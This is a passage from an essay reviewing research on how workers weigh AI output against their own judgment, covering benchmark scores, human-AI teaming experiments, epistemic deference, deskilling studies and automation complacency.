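Scores have risen fast. The best AI passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The newest figure is for Fable 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It scored 41.3%, against about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in comparisons published by Anthropic and cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

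Hinchcliffe doesn't say who graded the work behind the 41.3%. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human grading of older models. On GPT-5.5, which wasn't among those models, the judge gave a pass rate of 17.9%, while human graders found 6.25%. An error of that size would be enough to explain the whole rise since July. But people probably did the grading, because the benchmark's rules call for human graders. In that case, the margin of error for 240 projects is about 6 points, and the rise is real.

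Even at 41.3%, the AI falls short of the freelancer on most projects. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work and excludes jobs that need conversation with the client, physical work, or months of waiting to see a result. It is also heavy on design and video, so it is less informative about the analyst's work than GDPval is. Her work may be among the easier kinds for AI, since Scale Labs lists report writing and data retrieval among the early successes.

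In the July findings, the AI's success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, so the time a job would take a worker is a poor guide to whether the AI will manage it. Another July finding is that bad work can look good. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was misshapen, and a client would have had to open the model to notice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image.

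Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI can take over a profession. Their employer, Epoch AI, then tried models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research institute, so these results are weak evidence about offices in general. But they show that an AI can deliver about two-thirds of what an employer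 asks for and still not produce work the employer would accept from a person.

All of these results compare the AI with a skilled professional, but a worker needs to know how it compares with her. An AI that matches people with 14 years' experience on half their tasks will probably beat a new graduate on more than half. So the young employees in GoTo's survey who say they trust AI over their own judgment may have better reason to do so than their managers have.

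Estimates also go out of date. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI has mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If so, workers who formed their opinion of AI some time ago are more likely to underrate it than to overrate it. If the AI's success rate on the analyst's unusual tasks rose from 45% to 75%, her habit of overriding it there would start to reduce the number of answers she gets right.

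### People and AI together

In the worked example, the analyst can beat the AI by combining its answers with her own. Experiments suggest that people rarely manage this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

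The analyst would produce the same pattern if she followed the AI on a random half of her tasks. She would be right 77.5% of the time, which is better than the 70% she gets alone but worse than the 85% she would get by always accepting the AI's answers.

People and AI working together tended to outperform either alone in experiments where the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, someone who trusts AI over herself because she is weak at a task may also be weak at spotting the AI's errors. The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains, but far fewer experiments had tested them.

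The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them did not test language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written patient cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 helped the doctors little, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

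*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which a more structured arrangement helped. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. These clinicians averaged 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those who used their normal resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so there is no sign that the clinicians added anything to it. However, both trials used written cases that already contained everything the AI needed, so they didn't measure what a doctor might notice in person, such as a limp.

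Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested the value of such extra information in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses, while the clinical history did.

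Agarwal and colleagues trace the wasted predictions to two errors. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving its prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the prediction and their reading as independent, although both came from the same image.

Counting the same evidence twice and giving the AI too little weight can offset each other, as a made-up case shows. Before looking at an X-ray, a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not. Her own reading gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour, and the AI gives 6 to 1. If the two were independent, she could multiply them and get 18 to 1, or 95%. But if the AI has already picked up everything she saw, the correct odds are the AI's 6 to 1, or 86%. If she multiplies but also gives the AI only half its proper weight (by taking the square root of 6), she gets about 7 to 1, or 88%, which is close to the correct figure.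 When she and the AI disagree, giving the AI too little weight does more damage because nothing offsets it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, it is usually best to give each X-ray either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This is the same arrangement as in the last row of the analyst's table, except that someone else decides who handles each case.

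GDPval includes a more hopeful estimate of people and AI working together. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that experts could save time and money by trying a model first, reviewing the result, trying again if it was unsatisfactory, and doing the job themselves if that failed too. But the calculation assumes the expert can tell a satisfactory result from an unsatisfactory one, which the doctors and radiologists had trouble doing.

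### Should the AI's answer replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about how a person should treat someone who knows better. Their arguments are about human experts but apply fairly well to AI. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that if I have good grounds to think an authority is more likely than I am to reach the truth, the authority's verdict should replace my own reasons rather than just be added to them. Philosophers call this idea preemption, and Zagzebski adapts it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority.

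The argument for always deferring to a more reliable authority is based on track records. Someone who weighs the authority's verdict against her own reasons will sometimes override it. Unless she is especially good at choosing when to do so, this will hurt her accuracy more often than it helps, because the authority is right more often than she is. For example, the analyst who follows the AI on a random half of her tasks is right 77.5% of the time, instead of the 85% she would reach by always following it.

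Jennifer Lackey argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that we should treat an expert as an adviser, whose word we weigh as evidence with everything else we know. Her main objection to replacing our own reasons with an expert's word is that a person who does so has no way to recognise an outrageous verdict, such as a trusted religious leader's approval of something monstrous. A milder workplace example is an analyst who has let an AI's answers replace her own reasons. If the AI reports that the market grew by 1,400%, she would put that figure in the client's presentation.

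Zagzebski can answer that an authority keeps its standing only as long as one has good grounds for granting it, and a growth rate of 1,400% removes those grounds. That seems right, but the analyst needs what she already knows about markets to see that the figure is absurd. She therefore can't have set her own reasons aside completely, and Lackey has the stronger argument on this point. A weaker form of preemption survives, in which a worker ignores her own reasons in ordinary disagreements and uses them only to reject absurd answers, but she would then miss a wrong figure that looked plausible, such as 14%.

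The two views require a worker to know different things. On Zagzebski's, she must know that the AI is right more often than she is on this kind of task, and she must recognise the kind before she reads the AI's answer. Her accuracy then depends on how finely she divides her tasks. If she treats all her work as one kind, preemption makes her right 85% of the time. If she separates routine tasks from unusual ones, she relies on her own judgment for the unusual ones, where the AI is no authority, and is right 90% of the time.

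Lackey's view requires the worker to know more, including how strong the AI's answer is as evidence, how strong her other evidence is, and whether any of this evidence shares a source. Suppose an AI that gets 95% of growth figures right gives a figure of 14%, while three trade newsletters, each right 80% of the time, all give 4%. No newsletter is as reliable as the AI, so a worker who follows Zagzebski keeps the 14%. But assume that either the AI or the newsletters are right. If the newsletters did their research independently, the chance that 4% is correct is about 77%. If two of them copied the figure from the third, it is only about 17%. Weighing the evidence therefore gives a better answer here only if the worker knows how the newsletters get their numbers.

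Lackey's method can therefore achieve more, up to 95.5% in the analyst's case if her errors are independent of the AI's. But Zagzebski's is harder to get wrong, and the radiologists' results suggest that this matters a lot, since even trained professionals weighed the AI's evidence badly. Following the AI looks like the better default for routine tasks where it has a long record that someone has checked. Weighing its evidence makes more sense when the worker knows something the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had the clinical history.

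Most workers know neither success rate, so they can't properly apply either view. An analyst could estimate both roughly by answering 50 old questions of each kind herself, then putting them to the AI and looking up the correct figures. If the gap is as large as the 25 points in the example, 50 questions would usually show which of them is more accurate, though she would have to repeat the test when her employer switched to a new model.

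## How people compare the AI with themselves, and how use changes the comparison

Few workers ever test themselves and an AI on the same set of questions, so they compare the two from impressions. A worker has an impression of how well the AI would do a task and of how well she would do it alone, and she is more inclined to use the AI if she thinks it would do better. Either impression can be wrong, and using the AI can change both.

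### Trust minus self-confidence

*Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992) analyses how process-control operators responded to faults in a system they were running. It proposes that people choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automatic controllers with their confidence in doing the job by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave its three automatic controllers on or take over from them, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they went along.

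In its simplest form, the model is a subtraction:

D = T − S

An operator uses an automatic controller when her trust in it exceeds her confidence in doing its job herself by more than a certain amount. That amount reflects a personal bias, which is low for people who like automation and high for people who don't.

Suppose b is zero for an operator who rates her trust in the machine at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 8. D is −1, so she works by hand. Then she has a bad day and her self-confidence drops to 5. D is now +2, so she switches to automatic control, although her trust in the machine is still 7. If her employer had asked only how much she trusts the machine, she would have given the same answer both times. Her answer to GoTo's question, about trusting AI more than one's own judgment, would have changed, but it would not have shown that the cause was her lower self-confidence.

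The example assumes that self-confidence can change while trust stays the same, and Lee and See report that it can. In a 1994 analysis by Lee and Moray, operators' trust was specific to each controller and independent of their self-confidence. Operators with low self-confidence were more inclined to use automatic control.

The model also fitted Lee's data well, accounting for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. But these figures include the effect of personal biases and come from a version of the model that follows operators over time, in which trust and reliance change slowly, so they don't show how much behaviour T − S explains by itself. A fault, for example, lowers trust most at once and continues to have a smaller effect for several trials.

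Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the model on a newer task with 155 undergraduates. The students matched package codes on one half of a screen while a truck slowly filled on the other half. Once the truck was full, they had three seconds to dispatch it. An automatic alert could tell them when the truck was full, and it was right for 13 trucks out of 15. Each student decided twice whether to have the alert on.

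Students who never turned the alert on rated their self-confidence far above their trust, and the gap was smallest among those who turned it on both times. Self-confidence accounted for more of this difference than trust did. It fell steadily as use rose from never to once to twice, while trust was lowest among students who never used the alert and about the same in the other two groups.

Patton collected these ratings after each choice to avoid prompting students to think about trust before they chose. But the choice may have shaped the ratings, since a student who has just dispatched trucks without help has a reason to say she is good at it.

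When the package codes were harder to tell apart, students matched 81% of packages instead of 93%, and dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%. Their confidence in dispatching trucks was about the same (6.33 out of 10 instead of 6.55, which could be chance), and so was their use of the alert. They did worse but didn't feel less able, so they didn't ask for more help. In a later experiment, where students had to spot hostile ships, Patton found that their use of automation followed how hard the work felt.

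People can badly misjudge how a machine's performance compares with their own. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation copied each participant's behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. Participants were still more confident in themselves than in the machine.

D also does not determine every choice. Patton cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still used it some of the time. A worker might do the same with an AI system to save effort or out of curiosity.

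Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that self-confidence matters even more. People in their experiment solved chess puzzles with suggestions from an AI. Whether they accepted a suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not on their confidence in the AI. When the AI performed poorly, people often blamed themselves, which lowered their self-confidence and made them more likely to follow the same poor AI again.

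If that pattern holds in offices, a bad AI system could lead workers to rely on it more. But the pattern comes from only one experiment on one game, and Patton's students differed in trust as well as self-confidence. I expect trust to matter more when people use several AI systems of obviously different quality, because their trust would then vary more and their choices could follow it.

### How far advice moves people

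Patton's students had to turn the alert on or leave it off, but advice can also move a person part of the way. To measure how far, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for a second estimate. From the three numbers they calculate the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure with 202 people who guessed someone's weight from a photograph. If a participant first guesses 143 pounds, sees the advice of 163 pounds and changes her guess to 152, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, so her weight on advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if she kept her first guess and 1 if she switched to 163.

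Weight on advice has an advantage over a survey because it records what people do with advice, often with money at stake. But it doesn't measure whether they were right to change their estimates. An analyst who replaces her correct estimate of 4% with the AI's incorrect 14% has a weight on advice of 1, and so does one who replaces an incorrect 14% with the AI's correct 4%. The measure also requires numerical estimates, so it can't easily capture how much of an AI's argument a worker has used in a report.

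### Why people seem both to like and to dislike algorithms

Logg and colleagues showed all their participants the same advice, 163 pounds, which was close to the correct answer of 164. Some read that an algorithm had calculated it, and others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and the second only 0.30. Logg and colleagues call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. They found it again when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would be attracted to whom. They also asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

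Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well the applicant had done. Before a round of ten paid forecasts, they chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count for all ten. They could earn a dollar for each one that came close to the truth.

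Before deciding whether to use the model, some participants watched it make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. The model forecast better than people did in all five of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, but participants who had watched it were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it beat their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person after the same mistake. Equal errors therefore lower trust in the model (T) more than confidence in oneself (S), so the difference between them (D) falls even when the model forecasts better.

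The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) likewise describes the aversion as especially strong in people who have seen an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no errors, because they got the advice only once and did not learn the true weight before revising their guess.

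The papers also make different comparisons. The gap between 0.45 and 0.30 shows that participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, not that they preferred the algorithm to themselves. The average participant gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and her own first guess a weight of 0.55. If she had to choose one or the other for ten rounds, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, she might well choose her own guesses. She would then count as appreciating algorithms in one study and as averse to them in the other, without having changed her mind.

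Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm weakened when they were choosing between it and their own estimate instead of someone else's. People can rank themselves first, the algorithm second and a stranger third, as some executives may do with AI and their colleagues.

Even people who preferred the algorithm's advice to a person's gave it too little weight. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually move halfway toward it, a weight of 0.5, but people typically give it 0.30 to 0.35. The 163-pound estimate was an average of 415 guesses, so if everyone's errors were independent and of similar size, the best weight would be 415/416, or nearly 1. The description that participants read didn't mention the number 415, so we can't fault them for giving the estimate less weight than that.

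Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and lost accuracy as a result. High self-confidence is an obvious explanation, but the professionals may also have trusted the algorithm less.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of Logg and colleagues' paper, reports another way to reconcile the findings, which is that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This fits the experiment on romantic attraction, where participants played matchmaker, but not the photograph task, where they guessed for their own chance at a bonus.

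People's stated preferences may also differ from their behavior. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aid unused.

Many workers trust AI over themselves while also complaining about its output, which is odd if seeing errors drives people away from algorithms. The most likely reason is a difference in feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the true answer after every practice forecast, whereas an analyst may never learn that a growth rate from the AI was false. The errors she does notice tend to be in work she knows well. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose mistakes lowered drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. By analogy, a worker would be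 most forgiving of the AI on subjects she knows least, where she is also least able to catch its errors.

### Confidence among people who use language models

The experiments so far used controllers, alerts, chess suggestions and statistical forecasts. The closest evidence on language models at work comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, by Hao-Ping Lee (not the Lee of the pasteurisation plant), Sarkar and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI in their jobs. For each one, the workers reported how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether they had thought critically.

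Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers who were more confident in themselves reported more. This is what we would expect if reliance depends on trust in the AI minus self-confidence (T − S), assuming that people who rely on the AI more think less about its output.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, probably can't explain the result. It would make people report both more confidence in the AI and more critical thinking, but Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found that more confidence went with less critical thinking. Relying on workers' memories of their own thinking is a bigger problem, because someone who takes pride in her judgment may remember using it even when she didn't. Less critical thinking also isn't always a mistake, since a worker who asks the AI to sort a list alphabetically has little to think about. The survey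 didn't establish whether the AI was right when people thought less.

In the first of two studies in *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had done the problems without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

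This result doesn't directly show inflated self-confidence, because S is a person's estimate of how she would do *without* the machine, and Fernandes and colleagues asked about scores achieved with it. Someone who gets 13 right with ChatGPT and believes she got 17 has overrated a joint effort, and the effect on her reliance depends on whether she credits ChatGPT or herself. If she thinks ChatGPT supplied the extra 4, her trust is too high and she will rely on it more. If she thinks she supplied them, perhaps by catching its mistakes, her self-confidence is too high. The model then predicts that she will rely on it less when she has the choice, though she may also pass on its errors because she believes she would have noticed them.

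### From less practice to more reliance

So far, T and S have mostly been single measurements. Over months of use, they may affect each other. A worker who gives the AI more of her tasks practises less, so her skill weakens and her self-confidence drops. D then rises, and she gives the AI still more tasks.

Lee and See describe a similar process with trust. An operator who initially trusts the automation slightly more than a colleague does turns it on, sees it work and trusts it more. The colleague works by hand, so she doesn't see what it can do and has no reason to change her mind. Self-confidence can work in a similar way, because a worker who always uses the AI never finds out how she would have done alone.

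A made-up example shows how quickly two people could diverge. Two analysts both rate their trust in the AI at 7 out of 10, but one rates her trust in herself at 6.5 and the other at 7.5, so the first uses the AI and the second doesn't. If self-confidence rises by 0.1 with each month of practice and falls by 0.1 with each month without it, their self-ratings after ten months are 5.5 and 8.5. The gap between them has grown from 1 point to 3, even though their trust in the AI hasn't changed.

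Real workers follow this path only if each step in it holds. The results from Lee's operators, Patton's students, and Chong and colleagues' chess players support the step from low self-confidence to reliance, with the reservations already given. For the step from lost practice to weaker skill, Bainbridge raised the same worry about plant operators in 1983.

The most discussed recent evidence that using AI can weaken people's own skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share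 in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors worse at working without it. That may be right, but the study did not randomise the doctors, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Doctors at the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI switched on, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. Since AI is supposed to raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If so, part of the six-point drop does not reflect a loss of skill.

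The drop may also reflect attention more than ability. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations, but long enough to get used to a machine that points things out. A doctor can still have all her old skill and miss things because she is waiting for a signal that isn't coming. The result is the same for the patient, but the difference matters for the loop, because a habit of attention may return within days of working alone, while a lost skill has to be learned again.

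A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete coding tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, while those who had written the code by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

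Because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random, the AI very probably caused the gap in scores. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, so the result runs against their employer's commercial interest. But the programmers failed to learn a new skill in about an hour rather than losing one they already had, so the result applies more to the junior analyst who has only ever edited AI summaries than to her manager.

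The AI group's scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who handed the task over scored poorly, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or wrote the code themselves and asked questions, did about as well as the people without it. These subgroups were small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Still, people can use AI and keep practicing, and the loop occurs only if they go without practice.

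The weakest step in the loop is the one from losing skill to losing self-confidence, because it requires people to notice that they have gotten worse at a task. Patton's students did worse on the harder version without feeling any less able, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated how well they had done. A worker whose AI-assisted reports keep earning praise has even less reason to suspect that her own skill has declined.

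Practice might affect self-confidence directly, apart from any effect on skill. Patton describes an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which people who did a task by hand before trying the automation felt more confident in themselves than people who did it in the opposite order. In Patton's own experiment, the order made no such difference to the gap between students' confidence and their trust. Students who started by hand did use the alert more, possibly because they had experienced working without it. Neither experiment followed people for months, so we can't conclude from them how years of working with AI affect self-confidence.

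The largest study of confidence and AI use is by Sarah Baldeo (2026), a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University. As Asianet Newsable reports, Baldeo had 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada use commercial AI programs for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. Afterwards, 58% said the AI had done most of the thinking. They also reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less sense of owning their ideas. People who had questioned, changed or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence and a stronger sense of ownership.

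The correlation in Baldeo's study could arise because passive use wears down self-confidence, or because people with little self-confidence let the AI do the thinking. Lee, Patton and Chong and colleagues already have evidence for the second explanation, but Baldeo's study can't separate the two. Measuring confidence before the tasks as well as after would help, as would telling a random half of the participants to challenge every suggestion. Baldeo advises people to try a problem themselves before turning to AI, which may be good advice, but the correlation alone doesn't support it.

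No study mentioned here has followed the same workers through the whole cycle, from less practice to weaker skill, lower self-confidence and more reliance. Few AI researchers seem to be trying to. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. But they searched by keyword and mostly left out medical and psychological journals, where studies like that of Budzyń and colleagues appear.

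Ibrahim and colleagues argue, without testing it, that people who lose skill because they stop solving problems themselves may also become worse at judging how far to trust the AI. In the model, T would then become inaccurate along with S, because an analyst who has lost her feel for market figures learns less about the AI from each summary she reads. They also answer the common objection that calculators weakened people's mental arithmetic and nobody minds. A language model is less reliable than a calculator, which is almost always right, and it may replace several broad skills instead of one narrow one. Those skills include the critical reasoning that people need to check the model.

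A fall in self-confidence can help, though, when a worker's skill has also fallen. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the analyst got 900 right by using the AI on routine tasks and her own judgment on the 200 unusual ones, where she was right 70% of the time and the AI 45%. Suppose lost practice cuts her own rate on the unusual tasks to 40%. If her self-confidence falls too, she will give those tasks to the AI as well and get 850 right. That is now the best she can do, so she isn't over-relying on the AI, but she gets 50 fewer right than before she lost skill. If she still believes she is right 70% of the time, she will keep overruling the AI on the unusual tasks and get only 840 right.

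## Complacency: how people stop watching a machine that usually works

An analyst who lets the AI write her summaries still has to decide how closely to check them. Under most definitions, she is complacent if she is monitoring the system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The second condition is difficult because it depends on how many figures she should have checked, which researchers have argued about for more than 20 years.

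The first experiments on complacency didn't wait for an answer. They counted the failures that people missed.

### A flight simulation with three tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part, in four sessions of 30 minutes. They manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automated routine monitored the engine readings for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice these and step in.

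Parasuraman and colleagues defined the automation's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. Gouraud and colleagues report that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they did the engine task entirely by hand. Detection can fall far below that when the automation's reliability is constant. In the same three researchers' experiment with a complacency questionnaire, even the high scorers, who did better, caught only about half the failures.

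The main contrast in the 1993 result was between constant and changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose automation was always poor. Automation that gets noticeably worse every so often gives people a reason to look again, but they may get used to automation that fails at a steady rate, even quite a high one. Merritt and colleagues, however, summarise the result as showing the most complacency when reliability was both high and constant. They also cite a study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

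Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to watch the automation. These participants detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So the failures were easy enough to see, and constant reliability alone did not convince people that the machine didn't need watching. People watched it when they had attention to spare and stopped when the tracking and fuel tasks competed for that attention.

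Participants pay less attention to the automated task because neglecting it rarely has consequences. A participant who ignores the marker for five seconds sees it drift off target, but if she ignores the engine readings for that long, almost always nothing happens, because there is no malfunction or the automation catches it.

Studies of eye movements support this account. Merritt and colleagues cite one in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. Other researchers moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, but this didn't prevent complacency. Apparently people can have the readings in front of them and still not attend to them.

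Attention can also drift when no other task competes for it. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots approaching a landing were more inclined to think about unrelated matters when they had more automation and no need to interact with it. They could have used that time to plan the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that complacency frees attention for such thoughts, but they add that the mind may wander first and complacency follow. People with a single task may therefore monitor well only for short periods. The sessions in which they did well lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought even a motivated person could watch a quiet display.

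### What a clean record proves

People look away from the machine because they have other tasks to do. After looking away a few times without harm, they can also point to that record as evidence that it is safe, but the evidence is weaker than it seems.

Suppose a worker has checked *n* outputs from an AI and found no errors. If errors are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the run doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

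(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean outputs, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, someone who handles 50 outputs a week would see an average of 1.5 errors a week.

The true rate may be far lower. But to rule out an error rate of 1%, she would need about 300 checks with no errors, which would take six weeks of checking everything. Few people who have seen 100 good outputs in a row will check another 200.

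Some workers also see no errors simply by luck. If 1,000 workers each check 100 outputs from a system with a 2% error rate, about 133 of them will find no errors. They are the most likely to stop checking, although their system is no more accurate than anyone else's. Each one who stops checking and handles 50 outputs a week will let through an average of one error a week.

The formula assumes that a worker who checks an output always notices the error in it. If she would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6%, or three errors a week. Outputs that she never checked don't count towards *n*, however successful they felt. An analyst who has used 100 summaries and checked ten has a clean record of ten, which is compatible with an error rate of about 26%. (With so few checks, the exact answer is a little lower than 3/*n*.)

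Nobody does this calculation at work, so it matters how people judge a system's reliability. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyse three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been correct and estimated the chance that the next advice would be correct. In most conditions, the accuracy of the advice changed without warning. For one group, it was right 95% of the time for the first 40 ships, 55% for the next 40, and so on.

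The students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind the true rate and never fully caught up with it. The latest results also had a large effect. Strickland and colleagues compare several learning rules that might describe such judgments, and one of the simplest, the delta rule, has this emphasis on recent results built in:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

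The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the weight of the newest result. Suppose α is 0.1 and a worker thinks her AI is right 90% of the time. One error lowers her estimate to 81%, but six correct answers bring it back to about 90%. If she then gets 20 correct answers in a row, it rises from 90% to 99%. If she had already seen 100 outputs and gave every output equal weight, the same 20 answers would raise it only to 92%. A system that really is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting any particular 20 answers all correct, so such runs are fairly common.

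Strickland and colleagues also consider a rule by which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it becomes too strong, then change it all at once. A worker who learned this way might keep using the AI after two bad summaries and stop after the third.

Unlike the students, the analyst does not find out the correct answer every time. If she counts every summary that nobody complains about as correct, her estimate of the AI's accuracy will move towards 100% under the delta rule, regardless of its real accuracy, and it will move faster the less she checks.

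### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures alone. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argue that researchers must compare how often a person checks a display with an optimal rate, and that she is complacent only if she checks less often than that. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at them all at once, so even a perfect schedule will miss things. If a warning light comes on for three seconds and the best schedule allows one glance at it every ten seconds, someone following that schedule will miss it 70% of the time. Moray (2003) calls checking too often *scepticism* and checking at the optimal rate *eutactic* behaviour.

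How often the analyst should check the AI's figures depends on how long an error would take to fix. Suppose the AI gets one figure in 100 wrong and a check takes two minutes. If a wrong figure in an internal note takes an hour to fix, each check saves 0.6 minutes on average, less than the check takes. If a wrong figure in a client's plan takes ten hours to fix, each check saves six minutes on average, so she should check. Leaving the same 14% unchecked would therefore be complacent in the plan, but any resulting error in the note would just be bad luck.

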